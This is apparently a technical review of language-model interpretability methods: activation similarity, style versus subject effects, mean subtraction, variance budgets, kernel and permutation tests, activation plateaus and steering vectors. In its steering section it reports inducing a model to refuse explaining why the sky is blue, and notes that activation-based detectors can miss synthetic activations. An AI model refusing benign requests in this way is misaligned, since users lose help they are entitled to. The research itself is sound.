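Both texts respond to the same prompt, so most of the effect of subject should cancel. Adding the vector while the model wrote made its output more similar to what the user had actually written. Across six tasks, the improvement in one measure of overlap ranged from 0.2% for abstracts to 25.8% for titles of scholarly papers. The method generally worked best from about layer 15 of 32 onwards.

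In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) looked for style in activations without using examples of a style. They had a model answer the same prompt 30 times with some randomness, averaged the activations over each answer, and found the two directions in which these averages varied most. Another model then labelled each direction by comparing texts written with activations pushed towards either end. In Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the labels matched a stylistic property, such as sarcasm, that people had said they would like to adjust. In DeepSeek-7B-Chat, only 35.3% did, because the main directions reflected the structure of the answers more than their style.

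Neither result supports the claim that style outweighs subject. A direction for style can exist even if activations vary far less along it than they do with subject. Both methods also hold the prompt fixed, so the subject can't vary much. Thirty answers to one question may differ mostly in style only because they share a subject.

### What else changes with style

Changing a text's style often changes its tokens. Japanese and English sentences share almost no tokens, and capitals can split a familiar word into several unfamiliar pieces. So activations might follow style only because they follow tokens. The results for script and word order fit this explanation well, since romanising a text replaces most of its tokens, whereas shuffling keeps nearly all of them. Style can also change the number of tokens, which by itself affects the cosine similarity between average activations.

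Changing the style can also change the subject. A model asked to write about economics in a childish style may write about pocket money instead of interest rates, and some of the apparent effect of style would then be due to subject. Changing the subject can also change the style, if sentences about computer science are more formal than sentences about football.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all 24,000 sentences in the ten-by-twelve dataset, and it probably uses similar phrasing across subjects. That would make sentences on different subjects more alike than if different people had written them. The styles could also be more distinct than real ones if the model exaggerates each style to follow its instructions.

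The outcome also depends on the choice of subjects and styles. English to Japanese is a huge change of style, while economics to computer science is a modest change of subject, and there is no common scale for matching the two. One extreme style can dominate the result. Suppose eleven English styles each lie one unit from their common centre, and Japanese lies ten units from that centre. The distance between Japanese and English then contributes about 7.6 to B², while the differences among the English styles add only about 0.9. Style could therefore appear to outweigh subject in general when this is true only of Japanese.

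### A crossed design

To separate style from subject, we need texts on every subject in every style. The ten-by-twelve dataset and the literary groups already have this structure, but a better test would also deal with the problems above:

1. Write several texts on each subject, then have several people or models rewrite every text in every style. Check that the rewritten versions keep the content and have similar numbers of tokens.
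2. Run the model on all of them, leave out special tokens, and average the activation vectors of each text at each layer.
3. Compute the overall mean. The effect of a subject is the average over all its texts minus the overall mean, and the effect of a style is the average over all texts in that style minus the overall mean.
4. For each combination, subtract the overall mean and both effects from the combination's average. What remains is the interaction, such as a childish manner affecting economics differently from football.

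To estimate the squared length of each effect, one can divide the original texts into two halves, keeping all versions of a text together, then estimate the effect in each half and take the dot product of the two estimates. Their errors are independent, so they cancel on average. Squaring the length of a single estimate would give too large a value, because random differences between texts also add length. Averaging the dot products over subjects gives A², and averaging them over styles gives B².

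If the interaction is large, no single comparison of style and subject holds throughout. If it is small, B²/A² is a reasonable summary, but the effect of each style should be reported separately because one extreme style could dominate the ratio. For pooled histograms, the equivalent is to compare the average distance between styles within a subject with the average distance between subjects within a style.

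To find out how much of the effect comes from the tokens, one can compute the same ratio from the starting vectors in the lookup table. If B²/A² is 5 in the table and still 5 halfway through the model, the layers haven't changed how important style is relative to subject. If the ratio rises to 20, the layers have made style more important, and if it falls to 1, they have made it less important.

### Which kinds of style?

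The evidence for this explanation is strongest for language and script. Japanese text has the most recognisable histograms of the twelve styles, and changing only the script activates largely different units. The evidence for capitals is good but comes only from small models. In Phi-2, the average activation vectors of prose and code were clearly less alike than those of two samples of prose. This also fits the explanation, but prose and code usually differ in subject too.

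There is little evidence that tone, register, phrasing or the style of an author or publication affects activations more than subject does. Anger and childishness did affect GPT-2 Small's activations, but changing the question mattered more than rephrasing it, changing the news story usually mattered more than changing how it was told, and the Vox articles had little in common. So if two English articles on different subjects have similar activations, a similar tone is unlikely to be the main reason.

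Their common language could still contribute, but its effect is hard to distinguish from the shared mean m. If all the texts used to compute the mean are in English, the part of the activations that depends on English is the same in every text, so it ends up in m and not in b. Detecting it requires texts in other languages.

The Phi-2 figures give a rough idea of how large such a hidden part might be. If the average vectors for prose and code have equal lengths and a cosine of c, the part that distinguishes them makes up (1 − c)/2 of each one's squared length. For the cosines of 0.76 to 0.84 that Tuomi measured, this is 8% to 12%. Prose and code share the remaining nine tenths or so, so even this large change of format leaves most of the average vector unchanged.

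## How can the explanations be told apart on one dataset?

The four explanations imply different results when we change the texts or how we compare them, so we can test them all on one dataset that combines every subject with every style. For example, we could collect 20 texts of about 100 tokens on each of ten subjects, then write each text in six styles: formal English, casual English, all lower case, bullet points, Spanish and Japanese. We would run an open model such as Phi-2 on the resulting 1,200 texts and save its activation vectors at several layers.

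### What each explanation predicts

Suppose the average activation vectors of two texts with the same subject and style have a cosine of about 0.9. The table shows what should happen to this cosine if a single explanation accounted for all of the similarity.

| Explanation | Drop early positions | Compare single tokens instead of averages | Subtract the mean | Change style only | Change subject only |
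|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Little change | Falls | Falls to about 0 | Little change | Little change |
| Special tokens | Falls | Falls | Falls to about 0 if all texts have the same length | Little change | Little change |
| Shared mean | Little change | Little change | Falls to about 0 | Little change | Little change |
| Style | Little change | Little change | Stays high | Falls | Little change |

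The rows for measurement and the shared mean differ only when we compare single tokens, because averaging just magnifies the effect of a mean the vectors already share.

Text length changes the effect of special tokens because the first token makes up a larger share of a short text's average. Suppose the first token's vector has a norm of 1,000 and one token in 100 is a first token. First tokens then contribute 10 to the overall mean, but 20 to the average of a 50-token text and 5 to the average of a 200-token text. Subtracting the overall mean leaves 10 in the short text's average and −5 in the long one's. Two short texts would still look alike, but a short text and a long one would look like opposites.

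When a histogram pools all coordinates, comparing each coordinate's histogram separately serves the same purpose as comparing single tokens. If pooling hid differences between texts, they should appear in the separate histograms.

### The order of the tests

Several explanations can be partly true of the same model, so it helps to remove one possible cause at a time:

1. Save the raw residual stream, along with the document and position of each vector. Leave out the last entry that the Transformers library returns, which for Llama and Qwen2 is already normalised, according to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026).
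2. Drop the special tokens, and drop the same number of random tokens as a control.
3. Compare single tokens, then averages over 10, 30 and 100 tokens.
4. Estimate the shared mean from half of the original texts and subtract it from the vectors of the other half. All six versions of a text must go into the same half.
5. Split the remaining variation into parts due to style, subject and so on.
6. Repeat the tests on an untrained copy, to see which results need training.

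We have to remove special tokens before computing the mean because they can distort it. Suppose ordinary tokens have a shared mean of length 20 and deviations of length 30, so their expected cosine is 400/1,300, or 0.31. One token in 100 is a first token, with a vector of length 3,000 at right angles to the rest. It adds a component of length 30 to the overall mean. Subtracting this mean from the ordinary tokens removes almost all of their original shared mean but gives them a new shared component of length 30. Their expected cosine rises to 900/1,800, or 0.50. This similarity comes from the subtraction, but we might take it as evidence that the shared mean had nothing to do with the original similarity.

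*Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (2026) recorded activations at 63 points in Gemma-3-27B and discarded the start token's vector at each point before any analysis.

It's also best to subtract the mean before comparing styles, because a large shared mean can hide even a complete change of style.

### A variance budget

The last comparison requires some way to add up the different effects. We can write the activation vector of a token as

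x = m + b + a + c + t + w

As before, m is the shared mean, b is the effect of the style and a is the effect of the subject. The remainder now has three parts: the interaction c, a vector t that distinguishes a text from others with the same subject and style, and a vector w that distinguishes a token from the average of its text. If B², A², C², T² and W² are the average squared lengths of these parts, then

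average of ‖x‖² = ‖m‖² + B² + A² + C² + T² + W²

The equation is exact if every combination of subject and style has the same number of texts and every text has the same number of tokens. It needs no assumption about how the model works.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, used the same method, functional ANOVA, on prompts that differed in three months. A typical prompt gave a conference's start and end months, then a new start month, and the model had to work out the new end month. The researchers split the last token's activation into a mean, an effect for each month, and interactions between the months. Activations grew a lot with depth, mostly because the mean did, so they subtracted the mean and measured each remaining part as a share of the squared length of what was left, which is sensible for any comparison between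 layers.

Their results also show that we shouldn't treat interactions as noise. In the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, removing the interaction of all three months sharply reduced the model's accuracy. Keeping only that interaction and the mean made it more accurate than the unmodified model.

The budget can also include other factors. Song and Zhong used position and text, and they compare their decomposition to a two-way ANOVA. One could also split W² by the token the model is currently reading. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) found that the task and the current token together accounted for most of the variance in activations once the model had seen enough context.

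### Noise in the budget

With few texts per combination, random differences between texts inflate the budget, and they inflate some parts more than others. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* gives the weights for a table of averages with independent errors. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) used languages and emotions as its factors, but the same algebra applies here. For six styles and ten subjects, an error variance of v in each combination's average adds

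- 0.75 · v to the interaction, since (6 − 1)(10 − 1)/60 = 0.75
- 0.15 · v to the subject part, since (10 − 1)/60 = 0.15
- 0.08 · v to the style part, since (6 − 1)/60 ≈ 0.08.

The interaction therefore gains five times as much as the subject part. In the audio models, noise made up 13% to 22% of the uncorrected interaction.

Our errors aren't independent, because all six versions of a text have the same original. If the 20 originals about football happen to be long-winded, their versions in every style will be too, and the effect of this on the activations will be counted in the subject part. Splitting the originals into two halves and taking dot products, as in the crossed design, corrects for this. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used such a split to divide the activations for words into a part for the word, a part for its grammatical class, and an interaction.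 They found an interaction in all six language models they tested, so we should expect one between style and subject too.

The simple averages become unreliable if some combinations have far fewer texts than others. For such data, *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) recommends a mixed-effects model, which pulls averages based on few samples towards the overall mean. The paper deals with models' answers, not their activations.

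### An example with and without the first token

The numbers in this example are invented. Each text has 100 tokens. The first token's vector is the same in every text, has a length of 1,000, and is at right angles to all the other parts. The other tokens' vectors have a typical length of 10.

| Part of the average squared length | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Shared mean | 109.8 | 10 |
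| Style | 11.8 | 12 |
| Subject | 2.9 | 3 |
| Interaction | 1.0 | 1 |
| Differences between texts of the same kind | 3.9 | 4 |
| Variation within texts | 9,969.6 | 70 |
| Total | 10,099.0 | 100 |

With all tokens included, nearly all the variation within texts is the gap between the first token and the other 99. That gap makes the shared mean seem negligible, at 1% of the total, with variation within texts making up the other 99%.

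Text averages give the opposite impression. Averaging removes the variation within texts, leaving a total of 129.4, of which the shared mean makes up 85%. The next table shows the expected cosines between text averages, ignoring small cross terms.

| What two texts share | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Neither subject nor style | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Subject only | 0.87 | 0.43 |
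| Style only | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Subject and style | 0.97 | 0.87 |

If we include the first token, every pair of texts looks similar, and we would probably attribute this to the shared mean. If we leave it out, texts look similar mainly when they have the same style. The correct conclusion would be that the first token made unrelated texts look alike, and that style accounts for most of the remaining similarity.

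The ratio of style to subject is 4 in both columns because the first token is the same in every text and so adds to neither part. If the template differed between styles, for instance if each style had its own system prompt, the template's tokens would add to the style part and change the ratio.

Even without the first token, the result depends on whether we compare text averages or single tokens. After we subtract the mean, style makes up 60% of the squared length for text averages (12 out of 20) but 13% for single tokens (12 out of 90).

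### A mean from the wrong texts

The shared mean in the budget is an average over all the texts in the dataset. Subtracting a mean computed on a different kind of text, such as Wikipedia articles, can leave much of the similarity in place.

Suppose the average vectors for prose and code have a cosine of 0.8, roughly what Tuomi measured in Phi-2. Suppose also that both means have a squared length of 16, and the deviations of single tokens have a squared length of 84. If we subtract the prose mean from code, every code token keeps the difference between the two means, whose squared length is

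2 · 16 · (1 − 0.8) = 6.4

Averaging over the 100 tokens of a program reduces the squared length of the deviations to 0.84. The averages of two unrelated programs of this length therefore have an expected cosine of 16/16.84 = 0.95 before the subtraction and 6.4/7.24 = 0.88 after it. Subtracting the mean for code instead would have reduced the cosine to about zero, although the small drop makes it seem that the shared mean explained very little.

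If the two means were at right angles, the leftover after subtraction would have a squared length of 32, twice that of the original mean, and even single tokens would look more alike than before.

Diera and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the mean over exactly the texts they were comparing. They averaged over all the programs when comparing programming languages with one another, and included the English descriptions when comparing code with English.

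Subtracting the mean can make the angles between groups misleading. If we subtract the joint mean of equally many recipes and rulings, the two group averages become exact opposites, with a cosine of −1, however small the difference between them was. With six styles, subtracting the mean makes the average cosine between style effects of equal length −0.2. It's therefore better to measure the lengths of these effects than the angles between them.

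### Tests for a difference

The budget measures how large the effects are, but we also need to know whether chance could have produced them. We can test this by comparing two groups of texts one coordinate at a time, for example with a t-test on the text averages. Phi-2 has 2,560 coordinates, so at the usual 5% threshold we would expect 128 false positives even if the groups didn't differ. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.00002.

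This strict threshold can miss a difference that is spread over many coordinates. Suppose two groups of 100 texts differ by a tenth of a standard deviation in every coordinate. We would probably detect the difference in at most one coordinate. But if the coordinates are independent, the squared distance between the two group averages would be about 18 standard deviations above the average expected by chance.

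Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole distributions at once. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define its square as

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

where x and x′ are vectors from one group, y and y′ are vectors from the other, and k is a measure of similarity called a kernel. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

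k(x, y) = e^(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. MMD² is large if vectors are closer to others in their own group than to those in the other group. With this kernel, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. If k is the ordinary dot product, MMD² is just the squared distance between the two group averages, so it can't detect a difference in spread.

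The value of σ determines what counts as close. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) describes the usual choice, the median distance between all pairs of vectors. Adding the same vector to every activation doesn't change any distance, so a large shared mean can't keep this test from detecting a difference. But a few coordinates with very large variance can dominate the distances.

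Another approach is to train a classifier. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, label each example with its group, shuffle the examples, train a classifier on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the groups have the same distribution, the accuracy should be about 50%, with a standard deviation of

1 / (2√n)

for n test examples. With 400 test texts this is 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 56% would be 2.4 standard deviations above chance. Accuracy is easier to interpret than MMD, but a low accuracy might only mean that the classifier was too simple to find the difference.

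### Why whole documents must stay together

All these tests assume independent samples, but tokens from the same text aren't independent. The same problem occurs in studies of word frequency. *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) compared fiction by men and women in the British National Corpus. Men used the name "Matilda" 408 times and women used it 169 times. A test that treated every word as independent gave a p-value below 0.0001. But all 408 uses by men came from one book, and resampling whole texts instead gave a p-value of 0.78.

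They also split 400 texts into two groups at random 500 times, so that any difference was due to chance. A valid test should then give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The two tests that treated words as independent failed this check for 58% and 65% of the words, while the two best tests based on whole texts failed it for 3.6%.

For activations, a permutation test avoids the problem. Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests*, describes one for word counts, which we can adapt as follows:

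1. Measure the difference between the two groups, for example by MMD.
2. Shuffle the group labels among whole documents, so that all the tokens of a document keep the same label.
3. Measure the difference again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 another 998 times. The p-value is the number of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one, plus one, divided by 1,000.

The documents in the two groups should have similar lengths. Otherwise the test may detect the difference in length, since averages over short texts are noisier.

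In the crossed dataset, we test for an effect of style by shuffling the style labels among the versions of each original text. We test for an effect of subject by shuffling the subject labels among the originals, giving all six versions of a text the same label, because shuffling the versions separately would treat 20 originals as 120 independent texts.

### A detectable difference can be tiny

With enough data, a test can detect almost any difference. A classifier that is 50.6% accurate on 40,000 test texts is as many standard deviations above chance as one that is 56% accurate on 400.

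A classifier can tell two groups of activations apart very accurately even when the difference between them is small compared with the activations. Suppose the vectors in both groups have a length of about 100 and the groups differ only in one coordinate, which averages 1 in one group and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A classifier that checks the sign of this coordinate would be right about 98% of the time, but the difference would account for only 0.01% of the squared length.

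Something similar happens in real models. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of facts, one after another. A simple classifier could tell from the activations whether a name came from the first set or the last with over 90% accuracy, even for names it hadn't seen. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance level. Yet the groups overlapped substantially in plots of the activations.

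Houghton and colleagues found an effect that was detectable but small. They trained small networks on artificial languages, some of which had no interaction between a word and its class. On those languages, networks with a nonlinear activation function still showed an interaction distinguishable from zero in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. But the interaction's median share was only about 0.6% in the widest networks.

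The reverse mistake is to conclude that two distributions are the same because a test found no difference. The test may have had too little data to detect one. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) instead tests the hypothesis that the MMD is at least some chosen margin θ. Rejecting this hypothesis is evidence that the distributions are similar, which is what we need to support a claim that activations "barely change".

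We should choose the margin before looking at the results. Liu and Gandy also offer a way to calculate it from the data, as the smallest difference the test could reliably detect. But that margin depends on the sample size rather than on which differences matter. We could instead set the margin at 1% of the squared length. Resampling whole documents many times gives a confidence interval for the effect's share of the squared length, and we can call the effect negligible if the entire interval is below 1%.

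### Results that should change one's mind

Averaging is a good explanation if the cosine is low for single tokens and rises with the number of tokens averaged, as the formula for independent tokens predicts. If single tokens already have a cosine of 0.9, averaging can explain almost none of the similarity. Pooling over coordinates is a poor explanation if the histograms of individual coordinates are also nearly the same for different texts.

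We should reject the special-token explanation if, at every layer we test, dropping special tokens changes the results no more than dropping random tokens does. A large fall would strongly support the explanation, but only if we also removed later delimiters and template tokens.

A mean share near zero among ordinary tokens would rule out the shared-mean explanation. So would a cosine that stays high after the mean is subtracted, provided the mean was computed from the same mix of texts. If each style had its own mean, pointing in a very different direction from the others, the explanation would hold within each style but not across styles.

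The style explanation predicts that B² is much larger than A², so it is wrong for this dataset if the two are about equal. If B² is larger, we should recalculate it without Japanese and Spanish. If B² then fell from 12 to 1, that would mean the activations depend on language and hardly at all on tone or format. Finding no detectable effect from changing the subject supports the style explanation only if an equivalence test shows that the effect is small.

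## If the distribution barely moves, where is the information about the input?

The information about the input is in how each activation vector deviates from the shared mean. The deviation can be a tiny part of the vector and still determine the output, because each hidden unit in a later layer responds only to the vector's component along one direction, and large weights can amplify a small component.

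### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a model's activation vectors have only two coordinates. Two tokens in the recipe have the vectors (20, 1) and (25, 1), and two in the ruling have (20, −1) and (25, −1). The cosine between any two of these vectors is above 0.99, and the second coordinate makes up at most 0.25% of any vector's squared length. Yet a linear classifier can separate the recipe from the ruling perfectly by checking whether the second coordinate is positive.

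The same coordinate can determine the next word. Ignoring normalisation, suppose the score of "sugar" is 5 times the second coordinate and the score of "appeal" is −5 times it. The first coordinate affects neither score. In the recipe the scores are 5 and −5, so softmax makes "sugar" e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as "appeal". In the ruling the scores are swapped, so "appeal" is more likely by the same factor.

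The second coordinate distinguishes the texts because it hardly varies within each one. If its standard deviation were 10, a difference of 2 between the texts would be nearly useless. So a deviation's usefulness depends on its size compared with other variation in the same direction, not on its share of the whole vector.

### What a token looks like on average

Part of the deviation only identifies the current token. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, isolate this part by averaging over all of a token's occurrences. If c is the average vector of that token at a given layer, then

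x = m + (c − m) + (x − c)

where c − m depends only on which token it is, and x − c depends on the text around it.

For the 1,000 most frequent tokens, with every coordinate weighted equally, the token's identity explained 90% of the variance at the input of GPT-2 Small and about 25% by layer 11. In Gemma-2 2B, it fell from 85% near the start to about 15% in the deep layers. Late in these models, most of the deviation therefore comes from the token's context, including its position.

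They then tested whether one can predict c without running the model on any text. For each attention head, they replaced attention with its average over a large collection of web text:

average output for token s ≈ Σₜ Pₛₜ · v(cₜ)

Here Pₛₜ is the average attention that token s pays to token t, cₜ is the average vector of t, and v is the head's fixed map from vectors to values. The calculation starts from the lookup table, adds the predicted outputs of all heads, applies the MLP once to the result, and repeats this for every layer.

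The table shows the cosine between predicted and actual averages, averaged over layers. The mean over tokens was subtracted first, because the shared mean would otherwise make almost any prediction look accurate.

| Attention used for the prediction | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for each pair of tokens | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Same average for every current token | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
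| None from other tokens in the text | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.52 |

The predictions were worse for two Llama models. Average attention worked as well for them as for the other models, but applying the MLP once to an average vector poorly approximated the average of the MLP's outputs.

A token's average path through the network follows largely from the weights and the average attention. This average path is the same whether the token appears in a recipe or a court ruling, so apart from the tokens themselves, what distinguishes the two texts must be in x − c, the activation's difference from the average.

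### When the average stops being enough

Adler and colleagues also made a version for individual texts. It distributes a head's attention over the tokens that are actually present:

predicted attention from s to t = nₜ · Wₛₜ / Σᵤ nᵤ · Wₛᵤ

where nₜ is the number of times t has occurred so far, Wₛₜ is the head's average attention from s to one occurrence of t, and the sum runs over all tokens u in the text so far. Each token contributes its average value vector. Word order makes no difference to the prediction.

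They substituted these predictions for the heads' real outputs in Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, at 19 points in training. They did this at the 1,000 most frequent tokens, which make up about 65% of positions. Up to about step 100, the substitution barely raised the models' loss, even though the loss had already fallen by more than 3, equivalent to making the correct token about 20 times as likely.

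The penalty began to rise around step 128 and rose sharply from step 1,000 to 2,000, when Pythia models form induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The rise came at the same step in all three models, though the largest is 75 times the size of the smallest.

Early in training, a model's heads still spread attention almost as evenly as at random initialisation, so attention may not matter much yet. The early result therefore doesn't show that models at this stage make good use of average attention.

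By the end of training, the larger models predicted much better than the smaller ones, but with the substitution all three had similar losses. This suggests that larger models do better largely because of processing that depends on context. The substitution may exaggerate the effect, because it gives later layers inputs they never received in training.

### Departures from the average

If average attention predicts what a head would output without any context-specific computation, then the difference between the head's actual and predicted outputs should show where such computation happens. Adler and colleagues measured this difference as one minus the cosine between the two outputs, averaged over all heads. They compared it with how much the loss increased when they shuffled the context.

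| Prompt | GPT-2: departure | GPT-2: cost of shuffling | Gemma-2: departure | Gemma-2: cost of shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens that start to repeat | 0.46 | 7.09 | 0.54 | 5.03 |
| Five examples of a task, such as "hot: cold" | 0.37 | 5.86 | 0.50 | 6.33 |
| Web text | 0.29 | 2.53 | 0.47 | 2.72 |
| Random tokens without the repeat | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.21 |

The departure is largest for prompts whose next token depends most on context. But in GPT-2 it is as large for random tokens as for web text, although the order of random tokens hardly matters. Adler and colleagues explain that random sequences contain unusual combinations of tokens, for which average attention is a poor guide. A large departure can therefore come from unusual input as well as from useful context.

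They also ranked GPT-2's 144 heads by departure from their average. The top 20 included three induction heads and five heads that earlier research had identified as copying names. For one head in layer 9, they translated the eight largest departures into words, and all eight gave the document's topic. So what a single head adds beyond its average can contain information about a text's subject.

A head can rank low and still carry information about the text. Heads that always attend to the previous token rank near the bottom because the ranking averages over many texts first. Their average output depends on which tokens usually come before the current one, but in any single text they pass on the actual previous token.

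### Angle and length

One can also split an activation vector into its direction and length. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, did this for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They took the fourth-last token from each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages and compared every pair by the angle and distance between their vectors and by how much the model's predictions differed.

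In roughly the last third of the layers, tokens separated by smaller angles tended to have more similar predictions, while distance had no stable relationship with the predictions. Angle also matches the predictions better than distance in the two-dimensional example. The vector (20, 1) has the same prediction as (25, 1), but it is closer to (20, −1), at a distance of 2 instead of 5. Its angle with (25, 1) is only 0.6 degrees, compared with 5.7 degrees for (20, −1).

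Haim and McNamee's rank correlations between angles and differences in prediction are compatible with a large shared mean, because rank correlations depend only on order. Even if every angle were under ten degrees, the order of the angles could still match the order of the differences in prediction.

One experiment tested the role of direction using prompts about calendar arithmetic, such as asking which month is two months from March. In the late layers, turning the last token's vector to the average direction for a different answer, without changing its length, shifted the model towards that answer. Changing only the length had no such effect at any layer.

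They explain that the length h of the final vector multiplies every word's score by the same factor, so it can't change which word scores highest. The result is even less surprising because all three models normalise the vector just before computing the scores, which removes its length. A change in length can affect the scores only through the layers between the change and that normalisation.

Haim and McNamee also conclude that length encodes information about the context that doesn't determine the prediction. The evidence for this is weaker, because it rests mainly on the finding that distance doesn't track predictions, and they didn't test what information can be read from the lengths.

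### Does a small change always matter?

Many changes to an activation vector have almost no effect on the output. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved gradually from one prompt's activation to another's:

A + α · (B − A), with α going from 0 to 1 in 50 steps

A and B are the last token's vectors after the first layer. At each step, the mixed vector was inserted into the model's run on prompt A and processed by the remaining layers. The experiment measured how far this moved the final activation from its original value.

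Along the path between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text ending in "in" instead of "very", Qwen2-0.5B's output barely changed at first, jumped over a short stretch, and then barely changed again. The flat parts are called activation plateaus, and Janiak and colleagues call the areas they belong to stable regions. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate, so they infer that "mist" and "dust" lie in the same region. But they divided each curve by its own total change, so a straight line shows that there is no sharp boundary but doesn't show that the change is small.

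They repeated this with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token excerpts from books. The jump was steeper in larger models and after more training, while models with random weights had nearly straight curves. Results were similar in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. A path in Qwen2-0.5B typically crossed one boundary, yet hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer switched on or off between its two ends. Most gates therefore have little effect on the output by themselves.

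Moving in a straight line between two vectors also shortens the vector partway. The average of two equally long vectors is 71% as long as either if they are at right angles, and 97% as long if their cosine is 0.9. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) avoids this by rotating the vector at constant length, and describes the same resistance to small changes.

In GPT-2 Large, the plateaus become flatter with each layer that processes the mixed vector. Fixing the outputs of the MLP blocks along the path removes the plateaus, but fixing the outputs of the attention blocks makes little difference.

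Many mild steps can together produce a sharp jump. As a simple model, suppose each layer turns a position t on the path into 3t² − 2t³, which leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged and moves every other position slightly towards the nearer end. After four layers, 0.3 has become 0.005 and 0.7 has become 0.995.

### Real and synthetic activations

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, looked for such regions in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They rotated activations while keeping their length constant, and measured how fast the output of several later layers changed with the angle. Activations from real text lay in areas of slow change, which they call basins, and a barrier of fast change usually separated one basin from another.

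Turning a vector towards a random direction changed the output fastest at about 90 degrees. Two real activations with a cosine of 0.9 are only 26 degrees apart, so a barrier between them must lie within those 26 degrees. This reconciles the plateaus with the two-dimensional example. A vector can move a long way in most directions without much effect, while a much smaller move towards another real activation can change the output completely.

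They also made synthetic activations by drawing random vectors from a bell-curve distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. The layers treated the two kinds differently. Real activations usually grew slightly longer as they passed through a block of layers, while synthetic ones often shrank. At the best layer, this growth alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.965 in Qwen, 0.983 in Llama and 0.997 in OLMo. (AUROC is the probability that a measure ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance.)

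This is strong evidence that a matching mean and covariance can hide differences that affect the model. It doesn't explain why texts have similar distributions, since plateaus describe what later layers do with activations, not where the shared mean comes from.

We also can't learn much from these experiments about how natural inputs behave near a boundary. There may be no text that produces the mixed vectors on the path from "very" to "in", and we don't know how often real activations come close to a jump. The interpolations change one vector at one layer, while editing a real text usually changes many tokens at once. Finlayson and colleagues also removed most of the context in some of their tests, and they expect more complicated behavior when activations are very similar, such as those for the same token in slightly different contexts.

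### Using cosine similarity

The cosine similarity between random pairs varies so much from model to model that no single threshold for "similar" works for all of them. A threshold of 0.95 would count most random pairs as similar in Qwen3-8B but hardly any in the Llama model whose average is near 0.2.

Two activations can have a high cosine similarity, even after the shared mean is subtracted, and still affect the model's predictions differently, because a decision boundary may lie between them. Swapping one for the other inside the model and comparing its predictions is a better test of whether they have the same effect.

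### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a vector added to a model's activations to change the model's behaviour. If it is the average activation over examples of the desired behaviour, most of it may be the shared mean, which the model's activations already contain. Subtracting the mean leaves the part specific to the behaviour.

Jorgensen and colleagues tested this in GPT-J on six tasks, such as naming a country's capital. At layer 15, accuracy was 29.2% with the plain average and 45.7% after subtracting the mean. Subtraction didn't help at every layer, and the strength of the shared direction didn't predict which layers it would help. If the vector is the difference between two averages, such as the average for Chinese text minus the average for English text, the shared mean cancels anyway.

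Adler and colleagues found a similarly mixed result in Gemma-2 2B, where they added up the outputs of ten selected heads. When they chose the heads by an older method, subtracting the outputs predicted from average attention raised accuracy on antonyms from 57% to 82%. When they chose the heads by their departure from the average, the same subtraction lowered accuracy from 79% to 76%.

The right strength also depends on where the boundaries are. Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese, choosing the strength for each token so that its activation landed in the neighbouring basin. On web text, the model's top prediction was a non-Chinese token 6.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed strength and 18.7% for the unadjusted difference between the averages. The gain over the best fixed strength is modest, but it supports the idea that steering works by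 moving activations across boundaries. In another test, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused to explain why the sky is blue after they moved a single token's activation into a basin associated with refusals.

### Detecting unusual inputs

Some detectors flag an input if its activations are far from the usual mean, taking the covariance Σ into account:

distance² = (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)

For any set of vectors with mean m and covariance Σ, the average of this squared distance is exactly n, the number of coordinates. Finlayson and colleagues' synthetic activations therefore have the same average as real ones, up to sampling error, so a detector based on the average would miss them even though the layers process them very differently.

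Such detectors can also raise false alarms. Language and script clearly affect activation statistics, so harmless Japanese text may look more unusual than a harmful request in ordinary English. Measuring how far attention departs from its average isn't a reliable alternative, since random tokens scored no higher than web text in GPT-2 and lower in Gemma-2.

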